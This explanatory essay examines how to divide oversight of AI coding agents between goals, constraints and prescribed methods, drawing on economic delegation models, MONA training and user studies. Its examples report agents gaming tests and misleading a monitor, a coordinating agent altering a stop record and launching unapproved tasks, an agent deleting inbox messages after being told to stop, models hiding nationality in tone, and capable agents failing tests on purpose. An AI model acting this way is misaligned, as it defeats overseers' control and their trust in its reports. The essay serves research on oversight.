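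The monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten cases involved training data that imitated the tests, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor that approved the code (some cases were of more than one kind). The researchers did not report any of the 39 as the method for a problem.

These safeguards kept the cheating that the monitor detected out of the reported results and left agents free to invent their own methods. But the 2.4% cheating rate doesn't include any cheating the monitor missed. The researchers also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that put more weight on its score might hide its cheating better.

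A measure can also miss harm when nobody is gaming it. An agent could make the payment test pass but also delete an unrelated file that it considered untidy. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot by Qu and colleagues with 76 pairs of harmless coding tasks. The agent went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs, but never did so when the prompt ended with a statement of what it was and wasn't authorised to do. The statement was a constraint, so the agent didn't need prescribed steps to stay within bounds.

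### A workflow with approval at every stage

Some developers try to prevent such problems by controlling the whole process. Abdo and Brom examined one such workflow, which they had designed for Claude Code and used on nine pieces of work, including software, books and their own paper. The agent had to write a decision record, a specification, a plan and a list of tasks, and get the user's approval for each before continuing. Separate copies of the model then carried out the tasks, each with a list of the files it was allowed to change. After every block of tasks, a coordinating agent compared the files with an earlier inventory and was supposed to stop if it found an undeclared change.

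The coordinating agent recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six came from software that synchronised files with cloud storage, and only one came from an agent carrying out a task. The checks stopped the work in four of the 11 cases. In another, the coordinating agent recorded a stop, then tried seconds later to change the record to a pass. It edited the wrong line but went on to the next block anyway.

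The approval stages also failed at least once. The coordinating agent misread an ambiguous reply as permission to replace the figures in a book and added four tasks to the approved list. A reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. The coordinating agent edited them and started them within two minutes, without asking the authors, who later ordered it to undo the replacement.

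The workflow may still have prevented harm. The agents doing the tasks mostly kept to their permitted files, and the reviewing agent found problems it considered serious enough to block progress in the first versions of 15 out of 20 documents. But Abdo and Brom didn't compare these results with work done without the workflow, and they didn't verify that the reported problems were real. Claude Code also did much of the analysis, using records it had written itself.

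The audit tells us more about how such a procedure can fail. Nearly all the controls were instructions to the model they were meant to restrain. An overseer who prescribes a procedure for safety therefore needs a way to enforce it. Abdo and Brom suggest having ordinary software run the checks and impose the stops, though they haven't tested this. They cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which one agent loop reached 67 rounds when the limit of 30 appeared only in its prompt.

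### Rewarding steps instead of results

Developers can also control a model's method when they train it with reinforcement learning. They can train on outcomes, which rewards the final result, such as a passing payment test, or use process supervision, which rewards individual steps that an overseer approves, such as reproducing the double charge before changing any code. The overseer decides which steps the model learns to take, but doesn't have to write them in advance.

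Approving each step doesn't remove every incentive to cheat. Reinforcement learning normally credits an early action with the rewards that follow it. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer checks that each test is correct, and the agent earns a reward if the program passes them. The agent can learn to write correct but very easy tests, because they make that later reward easier to get.

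Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes this incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Let r(t) be the reward at step t. Ordinary training chooses the action at step t to maximise the expected value of

r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …

where γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA instead maximises

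rᴵ(t) + rᴬ(t)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Training at each step works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The environment gives any immediate reward.
3. The overseer rates how useful the action looks for the future, without seeing what it leads to.
4. Training makes the action more or less likely based only on the sum of these two numbers. Rewards from later steps never count towards it.

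The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful. The table gives an example with invented scores and γ = 1, in which the overseer slightly prefers varied tests.

| Tests the agent writes | Score for the tests | Later score for the program | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Very easy | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.88 | 0.88 |

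Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they allow a higher score later, whereas MONA favours the varied ones. Under MONA, the agent still earns a reward for the program at the second step, so it still learns to write programs that pass.

### What MONA prevented and what it gave up

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three simple settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, they trained a Gemini 1.5 Flash model on the test-writing task. Ordinary training produced easy tests and a high recorded score, but the programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA produced a lower recorded score and better programs.

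In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, for instance describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

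The monitor did little to stop the cheating. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its reward, so the model gained by mentioning nationality, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The cheating stopped because the first step no longer earned credit for the second.

The third setting was a grid on which an agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole. The game ended once a camera detected a block going in. An agent trained to maximize reward over enough future steps learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both into the hole. The agent trained with MONA pushed in only one block, as intended.

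In all three settings, MONA lowered the score on a flawed measure, and on the test-writing task it improved the real result. These experiments therefore don't show how much performance MONA would lose when the measure is sound. The expected drawback is that an agent won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Go has a perfect measure of success, so training with MONA would have lost such moves without any benefit.

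How well the overseer predicts outcomes also matters. When the researchers added random errors to the approval scores in the grid game, the agent solved the task less consistently. Letting the agent look a few steps ahead restored good performance without cheating, but the cheating returned when it looked too far ahead. Cheating also returned in the loan task when the researchers set the approval score by having a fixed copy of the model finish the task and checking the result. The overseer therefore has to judge the plan before knowing how it turns out, and written plans go wrong for the same reason.

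MONA doesn't prevent one-step cheating, such as writing a program that stores the expected answer to each test. It also leaves the agent with a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate. They advised against using it on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. Agents have become much more capable since then, but the experiments covered only two-step tasks and a small grid, so they are weak evidence about how MONA would affect an agent that works for days.

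### Could better measures and constraints do the same job?

A critic of method direction could point out that each of MONA's three problems has a simpler solution. The researchers could have based the reward on the better set of tests they already had. Ordinary software could delete the nationality before the model sees the application. A second camera could watch the hole. All three leave the agent free to find a strategy no overseer would have thought of.

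This objection is convincing when the overseer knows how the measure might fail, and so is the case for constraints. Qu and colleagues eliminated out-of-scope actions in their pilot by stating the scope, and Chen and colleagues used hidden tests and rules about data to keep detected cheating out of their reported results.

The case for setting constraints instead of prescribing steps is less convincing when the overseer doesn't know what to guard against. Wen and colleagues couldn't list their agents' tricks in advance, and patching one led to another. With MONA, researchers could stop an agent from learning a trick without first identifying it. Agents also break constraints. Abdo and Brom cite ANCHOR, a coding benchmark on which the best system met 70.1% of individual constraints, and only 19.0% of tasks passed every item on the checklist. But this counts equally against prescribed steps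 that exist only in a prompt, since an agent can ignore those too.

A simple calculation shows how better measures weaken the case for controlling the method. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time if it chooses its own method and 80% of the time if it can take only approved steps. Let h be the chance that the free agent causes harm that nobody notices, and let H be the cost of that harm as a multiple of the value of one success. If approved steps prevent all of this harm, they are worth their cost when

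h × H > 0.10

With h at 2.4%, the harm has to cost more than about four times as much as a success is worth. If hidden tests and enforced constraints prevent three-quarters of the harm, h falls to 0.6% and the harm has to cost about 17 times as much. (The 2.4% is borrowed from Chen and colleagues for illustration, and most of the cheating they detected was harmless.)

For the payment test, a fix that makes the code slightly untidy is far below both thresholds. A fix that charges thousands of customers twice could exceed both, so the shop might reasonably require an approved procedure for releasing changes to the payment system, even if it lets the agent choose how to find and repair the fault. The procedure would be less useful if the agent could skip a step, or if the person approving the steps couldn't recognise a dangerous one.

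## How should oversight divide between goals, constraints and methods?

An overseer can usually leave most of the method to a capable agent and control the work by stating the goal, supplying facts and enforcing a few constraints. The overseer can then require specific steps only where a mistake would be hard to undo and a check of the finished work would come too late. Economic theory gives a clear reason to prefer a constraint to a detailed order. The experimental support is weaker, because hardly anyone has given the same AI agents the same work under different divisions of control.

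### An economic model of delegation

Economists have long studied how much freedom a boss should give a subordinate who knows more but wants something slightly different. In Bengt Holmström's model, from work in 1978 and 1984, the boss chooses a set of permitted actions and the subordinate picks one. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, summarises two of his results. He found conditions under which the best set is a single unbroken range, and he showed that the subordinate should get more discretion as their preferences come closer together.

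Suppose the payment agent decides how much code to write, measured in hundreds of lines. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the agent can see it. But the agent prefers a larger amount, θ + b. If it writes a, the overseer's loss is (a − θ)².

If the overseer dictates one amount, the best choice is 0.5, or 50 lines. The expected loss is then the variance of θ, which is 1/12. If the agent chooses freely, it always writes b too much, so the loss is b².

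The overseer can also set a cap, c. When θ is below c − b, the agent writes its favourite amount and the loss is b². When θ is higher, the agent writes c and the loss is (c − θ)². The expected loss is therefore

b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

The derivative with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. With that cap, the expected loss is

b²(1 − 2b) + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³

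This holds for b below 1/2. The table gives the expected loss for several values of b.

| Agent's bias, b | Dictate 0.5 | Free choice | Cap at 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.4, letting the agent choose freely leads to nearly twice the loss of dictating the amount, but a cap of 60 lines does better than either. The agent can still use what it knows when the job needs very little code, and the cap limits the excess when the job needs more. Economists have proved that no other set of permitted amounts would do better in this example. When the bias reaches 0.5, the agent always writes exactly as much as the cap allows, so the cap has the same effect as dictating the amount.

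Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, extended the theory to more kinds of preferences. They found that a single range of permitted decisions is best when the agent's preferences are aligned enough with the overseer's. With other preferences, the best set of permitted decisions may have gaps.

An overseer might prefer to keep the decision and ask the agent how much code the job needs, but the agent has a reason to exaggerate. When b is 0.1, the most an overseer can reliably learn is whether θ is above or below 0.3. The overseer would then order 65 lines if it is above and 15 if it is below, for an expected loss of 0.031, about three times the loss from letting the agent choose. When b is over 0.25, the overseer learns nothing by asking. Wouter Dessein compared asking the agent with delegating to it in 2002. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises the result as showing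 that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the overseer's.

### When the overseer doesn't know the bias

Nobody can look up b for a real agent, but a cap doesn't have to be exactly right. If b is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, a cap of 70 lines gives an average loss of 0.055, compared with 0.083 for dictation and 0.100 for free choice.

The overseer may not know whether the agent tends to write too much or too little. If the agent's bias is 0.4 in an unknown direction, the overseer can require between 40 and 60 lines. An agent that writes too much would never choose fewer than 40 lines, so the minimum doesn't affect it. Similarly, the maximum doesn't affect an agent that writes too little. The expected loss is 0.075 in either case.

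*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the same squared loss to AI agents whose bias and capability are both unknown. In the model, the overseer tests the agent and then decides which actions to permit. The agent can pretend to be less capable than it is by doing badly on the test, but it can't pretend to be more capable.

Testing an agent's capability helps the overseer when more capable agents are less biased. The agents that deserve more freedom can then prove their ability, so the overseer can do as well as if it knew each agent's capability and bias. Testing is useless when more capable agents are more biased, because a capable agent could fail on purpose to get the permissions meant for a weaker, better-aligned one. The best the overseer can do in that case is offer every agent the same set of permitted actions. This result gives a reason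 to worry about AI companies' common practice of testing a model's capabilities before deciding how widely to deploy it, though Bergemann and colleagues call their setting oversimplified and offer it as a way to build intuition.

### What the model leaves out

The overseer in the model can check whether the agent obeyed the cap. Checking whether an agent was careful is much harder than counting lines of code. *Behavioural feasible set* cites a 1991 analysis by Holmström and Milgrom for the point that prudence, fairness and safety margins are difficult to measure and write into a contract. Capping what can be measured can also make other qualities of the work worse. An agent limited to 60 lines might cram its code into them and leave it unreadable.

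Squared error also understates catastrophes. Suppose the checkout breaks down whenever the agent writes more than 30 lines too many. With a bias of 0.4 and a cap of 60 lines, this happens whenever θ is below 0.3, or 30% of the time. An order to write exactly 30 lines prevents these breakdowns but raises the ordinary expected loss from 0.075 to 0.123. The order is better than the cap if each breakdown adds more than 0.16 to the loss, which is the ordinary loss from being 40 lines out. For a shop that could lose a day's sales, the order would easily be worthwhile.

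The model also assumes that the agent knows exactly what the job needs and stays within the limits. Real agents misread problems, and a cap on the amount of code doesn't help if the agent has misidentified the fault. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, also notes that agents are designed to try another path when someone denies a request. If an overseer blocks one command, the agent may get the same result with a different one.

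### Letting operators set the objective

Some designers of unmanned vehicles let the operator change the planning software's goals but leave the plan itself to the software. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), Clare, Cummings and colleagues report that this made no significant difference to mission performance or workload in the OPS-USERS simulation, though it did change other outcomes.

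The experiment divided 30 operators into three groups. One group had a planner with a fixed objective. Another could pick one of five priorities at a time, such as covering more ground, tracking targets or saving fuel. The third could select any combination of the five. Each operator ran two 20-minute missions, and in one the orders changed every five minutes.

Operators who could combine priorities answered questions about the mission more accurately than the other groups and rated their own performance and confidence higher. They changed the objective about 12 times per mission, compared with 28 for those who could pick only one priority.

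At first, when the orders were to search for new targets above all else, the group with a single priority found significantly more of them than the other groups did. But three of its members destroyed a target while their orders forbade it, and no one in the other groups did. If three violations had fallen at random among the 30 operators, all three would have landed in this group about 3% of the time. Clare and colleagues suggest that the extra adjusting gave these operators more chances to make a mistake, though poor training could also explain the violations.

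The ban on destroying targets was a constraint, but it reached the operators only as a chat message, and the software didn't enforce it. If the software had blocked launches until the orders changed, no choice of priority could have led to a violation.

Clare and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people used software to plan drone missions. They were told to get the most valuable targets in the least time, and by that standard they made the best plans when they couldn't change the software's objective. They later explained that they had also been weighing risk and distance, so their changes may have improved the plans by their own criteria even though the plans scored worse on the researchers' measure. An overseer who adjusts an agent's goal can therefore seem to be harming its performance when they want something different from what is being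 measured.

### Choosing how much detail to give

The Playbook planning system instead lets the operator decide each time how much to delegate. The operator can order a whole mission or fix its details. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested a simple version in three experiments with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Each operator led a team of up to eight robots against a team of the same size.

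In the first experiment, the delegation interface helped operators win more often and faster when they couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, operators did best when they could use both automatic behaviours and manual control, although this slightly increased their workload. Giving a robot a route point by point directs its method, so these operators gained from being able to do this some of the time.

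The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which Furukawa describes in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* (2005). Depending on the interface, an operator could set destinations, order a "play" such as patrolling a border, or order a "superplay" such as an attack involving several robots. The order could go to one robot, a group of any size or the whole team. Some interfaces fixed the type of order and its recipients in advance, while the most flexible one left both to the operator.

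Flexible interfaces improved performance with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight. Operators also reported a higher workload with eight robots, and with interfaces that only let them set destinations. The advantage likely disappeared because choosing how to delegate also takes time, and operators have less time to spare with eight robots.

Furukawa tested this explanation with a computer model of an operator, and the model's workload roughly matched what people had reported. But Furukawa had assumed that operators would have to intervene more often with eight robots and would take longer to decide when they had more options, so the simulation shows only that the explanation is consistent with the results.

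None of the RoboFlag interfaces left the robots to win the game by themselves, so the experiments had no goal-only condition. The results support letting an overseer give detailed instructions when necessary, especially when the automatic behaviour doesn't suit the situation. An engineer with one coding agent has time to do this, but an engineer with thirty probably needs defaults that work without the engineer choosing anything.

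### Why people give AI systems rigid instructions

Petridis and colleagues found that professionals wrote a "compass" for a colleague and "railway tracks" for an AI system, with specifications averaging 175 and 346 words respectively. The participants gave the AI system more detail because they expected it to follow the letter of an instruction and miss its purpose. One worried that an AI system told to "use a database" would pick a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would realise that the project needed something simple.

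Participants also expected the AI to "steamroll" ahead when something was unclear, picking one direction and pursuing it without stopping to ask. Some didn't trust its knowledge of their field, so they told it which sources to read. They assumed a colleague hired for the job would already know where to look.

Participants also kept their instructions to a colleague short because a colleague's attention is valuable, but they felt free to give an AI system thousands of files. One planned to have several pairs of agents compete, assuming the agents' time was free. All of these participants worked at the same large technology company, where they don't pay for the computing themselves.

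Much of what the participants wrote for the AI did not direct its method. Every participant specified outputs, such as a list of documents to produce, which belong to the goal. Eight named the sources to use, which can serve as facts or constraints. Some did dictate a method, including one who set out a literature review step by step, from the search criteria to the final synthesis.

Something other than a list of steps would better address several of the participants' worries. The instruction "Choose a database that one person can maintain" would address the worry about maintenance and still leave the choice to the AI. Participants wanted an AI system that would question a flawed request before starting, but they didn't want to have to give it the small talk and encouragement they felt they owed a colleague.

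Petridis and colleagues propose three ways to provide this. The AI could make a rough draft so people can check whether it has understood what they want. It could do a small test run of the whole job, such as a literature review with only a few papers, which would reveal missing permissions and skipped steps. It could also agree with the user in advance on when to check in. All three would let the overseer correct the agent after seeing some evidence, instead of having to anticipate every problem.

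The participants were thinking of the AI systems of 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, so their reasons may be weaker now. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking* reports that OpenAI now gives ordinary users much the same outcome-first advice as it gives developers, and suggests one or two firm rules to block unwanted behaviour.

### How people supervise agents in practice

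Users of Claude Code tend to stop approving every action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns, compared with 5% for new users.

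Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users supervise by watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong, rather than by checking each action beforehand. The data fit that explanation but don't prove it. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some new users may not have found the setting that changes this. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

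Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Only 5% of interruptions changed the requirements. The agent also stopped on its own, and in 35% of those cases it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches. The user then directs the method at the agent's invitation, after the agent has looked at the problem and worked out the options.

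A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions with the same agent. A model listed the decisions in each session. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Planning included choosing the approach as well as choosing what to do, so people were still directing the broad method while leaving most of the details to the agent.

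Users who knew more about the subject got more work from each instruction. An expert's prompt led to about 12 actions on average, and a novice's to about five. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and similar value, but experts may still have differed in other ways. The study doesn't compare success under different divisions of control, so it can't show that 70% and 20% are good proportions.

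### Should a person approve every step?

The case for requiring approval of every action is that agents work quickly and some of their mistakes are permanent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an agent that began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. It didn't stop when she told it to. If the software had required her approval, it would have blocked the first deletion until she approved it.

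Yan's own experiment offers some support for step-by-step approval. In a simulation, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. Another relied on a model to review the actions. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

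The standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32), and 14.5 points less than automatic review, mainly because people put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when asked later, they approved most of the overreach. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

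Asking users to approve each action still wasn't very safe. The figures imply that the group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, so users asked to approve each action blocked about 60%. Automatic review blocked about 54%, which isn't much worse, and users didn't have to spend time on individual decisions. The experiment probably also overstates how well human approval works, because over a third of the actions were unwanted. Someone who has approved 200 harmless actions in a row is likely to pay less attention to the next one.

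Evidence from real use also supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run automatically, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

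*Let the Agent Do It?* similarly warns that users may repeatedly approve actions out of habit or fatigue rather than trust. Software that learns from past approvals which actions to allow could then treat a tired user's clicks as a considered policy.

Giving good approvals is also hard. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an approver has to judge each decision as an expert would, foresee side effects, and keep track of the agent's plan and everything it has already done. Current interfaces don't support this. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that commercial agents often offer only one alternative, an automatic reviewer that users can barely control.

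Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could save users much of the attention that checking every action takes. A typical Claude Code session has about four prompts, each followed by about ten actions. At ten seconds per approval, checking all 40 would take nearly seven minutes. In other data from Anthropic, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, which would mean about one interruption every three sessions. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different uses of Claude and a model classified the actions, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. Even at 4%, the user would approve fewer than two actions per session.

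Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily improving safety. It would prefer that regulators ask whether a person is in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells the agent and would benefit from lighter rules, but the experiments on approval independently support its argument.

### Sorting the payment-test instructions

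The engineer's original instructions for the payment test contained a goal, two constraints and six steps. The table shows how the engineer could treat each line after accepting that the agent may know better how to find the fault.

| Original line | Treat it as | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make the payment-timeout test pass | Goal | It describes a result that anyone can check |
| Keep every other test passing | Goal | It is part of the standard for the finished work |
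| Make sure the customer pays exactly once | Goal | This is what the shop wants, and the test is only a way of measuring it |
| Do not edit the test files | Constraint | It protects the measure of success |
| Do not contact the live payment service | Constraint | A mistake could charge real customers |
| Open the checkout file and find the function that calls the provider | Fact | The location is useful, but the fault may be elsewhere |
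| Raise the time limit from five seconds to ten | Suggestion | It depends on a diagnosis that nobody has checked |
| Run the payment test by itself | Suggestion | It saves time, but skipping it does no harm |
| If it still fails, add a second retry | Suggestion, or delete it | It could charge the customer a third time |
| Run the payment test again | Goal | The shop needs a passing result for the final version, whenever the agent runs the test |
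| Submit the change for review | Required step | A bad change could charge thousands of people before anyone noticed |

Some of these choices are debatable. "Keep every other test passing" could instead be a constraint that applies throughout the work, but then the agent couldn't break a test even temporarily while making a larger repair. As part of the goal, it applies only at the end.

The engineer could now write:

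> Make the payment-timeout test pass, keep every other test passing, and make sure a customer whose first request times out pays exactly once. The call to the payment provider is in the checkout file. The provider treats each new identification number as a new purchase. The time limit may be too short, but nobody has confirmed this. Do not edit the test files or contact the live payment service. Submit the change for review, with the test results, before it goes live.

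The sentence about identification numbers, which wasn't in the original, is probably the most useful one here. If the engineer doesn't know that fact, the agent is free to discover it. The software should enforce both constraints, by making the test files read-only and blocking access to the live service, so that they hold even if the agent disobeys.

### When a step should be required

A required step has to earn its place. The review before release does so because it meets four conditions:

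1. Skipping it could cause harm that a later check would miss or catch too late.
2. A better test or a constraint wouldn't prevent the same harm more cheaply.
3. The shop can make sure it happens, for example by not giving the agent permission to release code.
4. The reviewer can recognise a dangerous change.

"Run the payment test by itself" fails the first condition. A rule that a manager must approve each edit might fail the fourth, if the manager can't read code. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong value in one of the commands that carry it out. If an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person is notified but has no control.

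Sometimes the process is part of what the overseer wants. A company may need a record that two people approved every large refund, even if an agent working alone would make better decisions. The approvals are then part of the goal, and the agent's success rate is the wrong measure of whether they were worthwhile.

People who study oversight mostly agree that dangerous actions deserve more attention than routine ones. They disagree more about how to identify dangerous actions and whether to make pauses compulsory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an approach shared by several major platforms, in which agents must be able to pause before consequential actions and continue only after an explicit, recorded decision. It also reports Microsoft's view that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. Anthropic thinks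 it is too early to mandate any particular pattern.

A selective rule works only if something can tell which actions are consequential. Deleting a customer database clearly is, but raising a time limit looks trivial and could still matter a great deal in a payment system. If the agent decides, oversight will miss any consequential action the agent misjudges. A fixed list of protected actions, such as releasing code or moving money, is cruder but doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that an agent can stay within its permissions and still do much more than anyone asked, so even a good list won't catch everything.

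People also disagree about how far to trust the agent's aims. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that handing over every kind of decision requires nearly perfect alignment, but handing over particular kinds can be rational with only moderate alignment if the agent knows or can do enough more than the person delegating. On this view, the shop could let an agent repair the payment code but not set the refund policy. Someone who fears that a capable agent would deliberately hide its aims, as in the model by Bergemann and colleagues, would be less willing to give it more freedom after a run of good repairs.

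It is also unclear who should oversee the agent. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) surveys how developers already do this. They set limits in advance, plan jointly with the agent, watch it work and review the result. Nearly all of this work falls on the user. Passi and Singh argue that the companies that build and deploy agents should share the responsibility, because users can intervene in time only if they have enough knowledge, visibility and control. For the payment test, the agent's developer could provide a reliable stop button and a readable log, and the shop could block the live payment service. The engineer would then only have to decide whether the finished repair is safe to release.

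## How can the cost of directing the method be measured?

An overseer can measure how much a prescribed method reduces an agent's success by giving the agent the same tasks with and without it and comparing the results task by task. Records of everyday work are a poor substitute because people tend to step in when a run is already going badly. Detailed direction also takes human time, which limits how many agents one person can oversee, but it may prevent harm that outweighs all these losses.

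### The basic comparison

In the goal-only arm of the experiment, the agent gets the goal and the relevant facts. In the other arm, it gets the same text plus the method. For the payment test, the engineer's six steps should be the only difference between the arms.

Both arms have to use the same agent because changing the model or harness can easily affect the outcome more than the method does. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a researcher who runs one arm in March and the other in April may be measuring the update. Alternating runs between the arms avoids this.

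Both arms of a comparison have to start each task from the same state. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a planned experiment in which one arm altered the code before the agent saw it and the other didn't. The tasks had the same names but were no longer the same, so Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid. An audit of *DetourBench* similarly rejected 142 pairs of problems because the two versions differed in more than the intended change.

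The facts are the hardest part to hold fixed, because steps often contain them. If the method names the checkout file, the goal-only arm has to name it too, or the experiment will partly measure the value of knowing which file to look at. In Khatri's instruction-file experiment, the notes that agents could look up were about 10 and 18 times as long as the original file for two of the three projects, so the comparison changed how much information the agents could read as well as how they received it.

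If only one arm bans contact with the live payment service, the other has more ways to succeed and more ways to do damage. The budget also matters, because a method may lead the agent to spend more. Jarmak cites work by Kapoor and colleagues in which retrying a model on short programming problems could match more elaborate agent designs at a fraction of the cost. If a method raises both success and spending, a fair comparison is with a goal-only agent given the same extra money.

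Whoever scores the results shouldn't know which arm they came from, and scoring errors can change the measured difference between arms. In the test of website guides by Gan and colleagues, automatic scoring gave both arms 49 successes with the 15-action limit. Human review put the guides ahead by three. With the 25-action limit, the same review cut their lead from eight to six. The reviewers checked only failures, so the corrected scores may still include some false successes.

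### An example with 200 tasks

Suppose a company runs 200 repair tasks in both arms and gets these invented results:

| | Method: solved | Method: not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only: solved | 110 | 30 | 140 |
| Goal only: not solved | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

The agent succeeds at 70% of the tasks with only the goal and at 62% with the method. The 156 tasks with the same result in both arms don't help to decide which arm is better. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results of this kind, uses only the other 44. If the method made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour either arm, and the gap between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about √44. The test statistic is therefore

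z = (30 − 14) / √(30 + 14) = 2.4

This gives a p-value of about 0.016. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 1.6 to 14.4 percentage points, so the company has good evidence of harm but only a rough idea of its size.

Pairing makes the experiment more sensitive because it removes the variation between easy and hard tasks. With the same success rates but 200 different tasks in each arm, z would be only 1.7, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. Even with pairing, if the true loss is 8 points and results differ between the arms on 22% of tasks, as here, an experiment with 200 tasks will detect the loss only about two-thirds of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 270 tasks.

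Tasks that the agent always passes or always fails add almost nothing to the measurement, so researchers may want to choose borderline ones. They have to choose separately for each agent. Of the 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted, six were borderline for exactly one of them. Choosing borderline tasks also makes the average effect larger than it would be in ordinary work, where many tasks are easy.

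### What the net score hides

The loss of 16 tasks in the example combines 30 losses and 14 gains. Another method might lose 60 tasks and gain 44. The success rates would still be 70% and 62%, but z would fall to 1.6, and the company would have reason to treat the two methods differently. If it could predict which tasks each method helps, using the first method only on those tasks would raise success from 70% to at most 77%, while using the second that way could raise it to 92%.

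Those upper limits are too high, because some of the gains are luck. With identical instructions, the agent may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. If the runs are independent, McNemar's test allows for this when judging the overall difference, but showing which tasks the method affects takes more than one run per arm. If the agent passes a task in all five goal-only runs and fails it in all five runs with the method, chance is a poor explanation.

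In Jarmak's tests, one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on five tasks, and a single task accounted for the whole lead. When Jarmak ran each configuration three times, the lead fell to 0.0035 and the advantage on that task disappeared. Much larger tests have the same problem. Jarmak cites an analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues of 60,000 runs on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, in which success rates from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, at least as much as many published improvements.

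Running the goal-only arm twice gives a baseline for how many tasks change result by chance. If 30 tasks change between the two identical arms, most of the 44 changes in the example would probably have happened without the method.

### Did the agent follow the method?

The 8-point loss is the effect of giving the agent the steps, which may differ from the effect of following them. Suppose the logs show that the agent followed the steps in 80% of the runs that included them and never took them in the goal-only arm. If the instructions affect only the runs where the agent follows them, the loss in those runs is 8 / 0.8 = 10 points.

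Discarding the other 20% of runs and comparing the rest with the whole goal-only arm would be a mistake. An agent may abandon the steps mainly when a task turns out to be hard, so the remaining runs would have easier tasks than average and the method would look better than it is.

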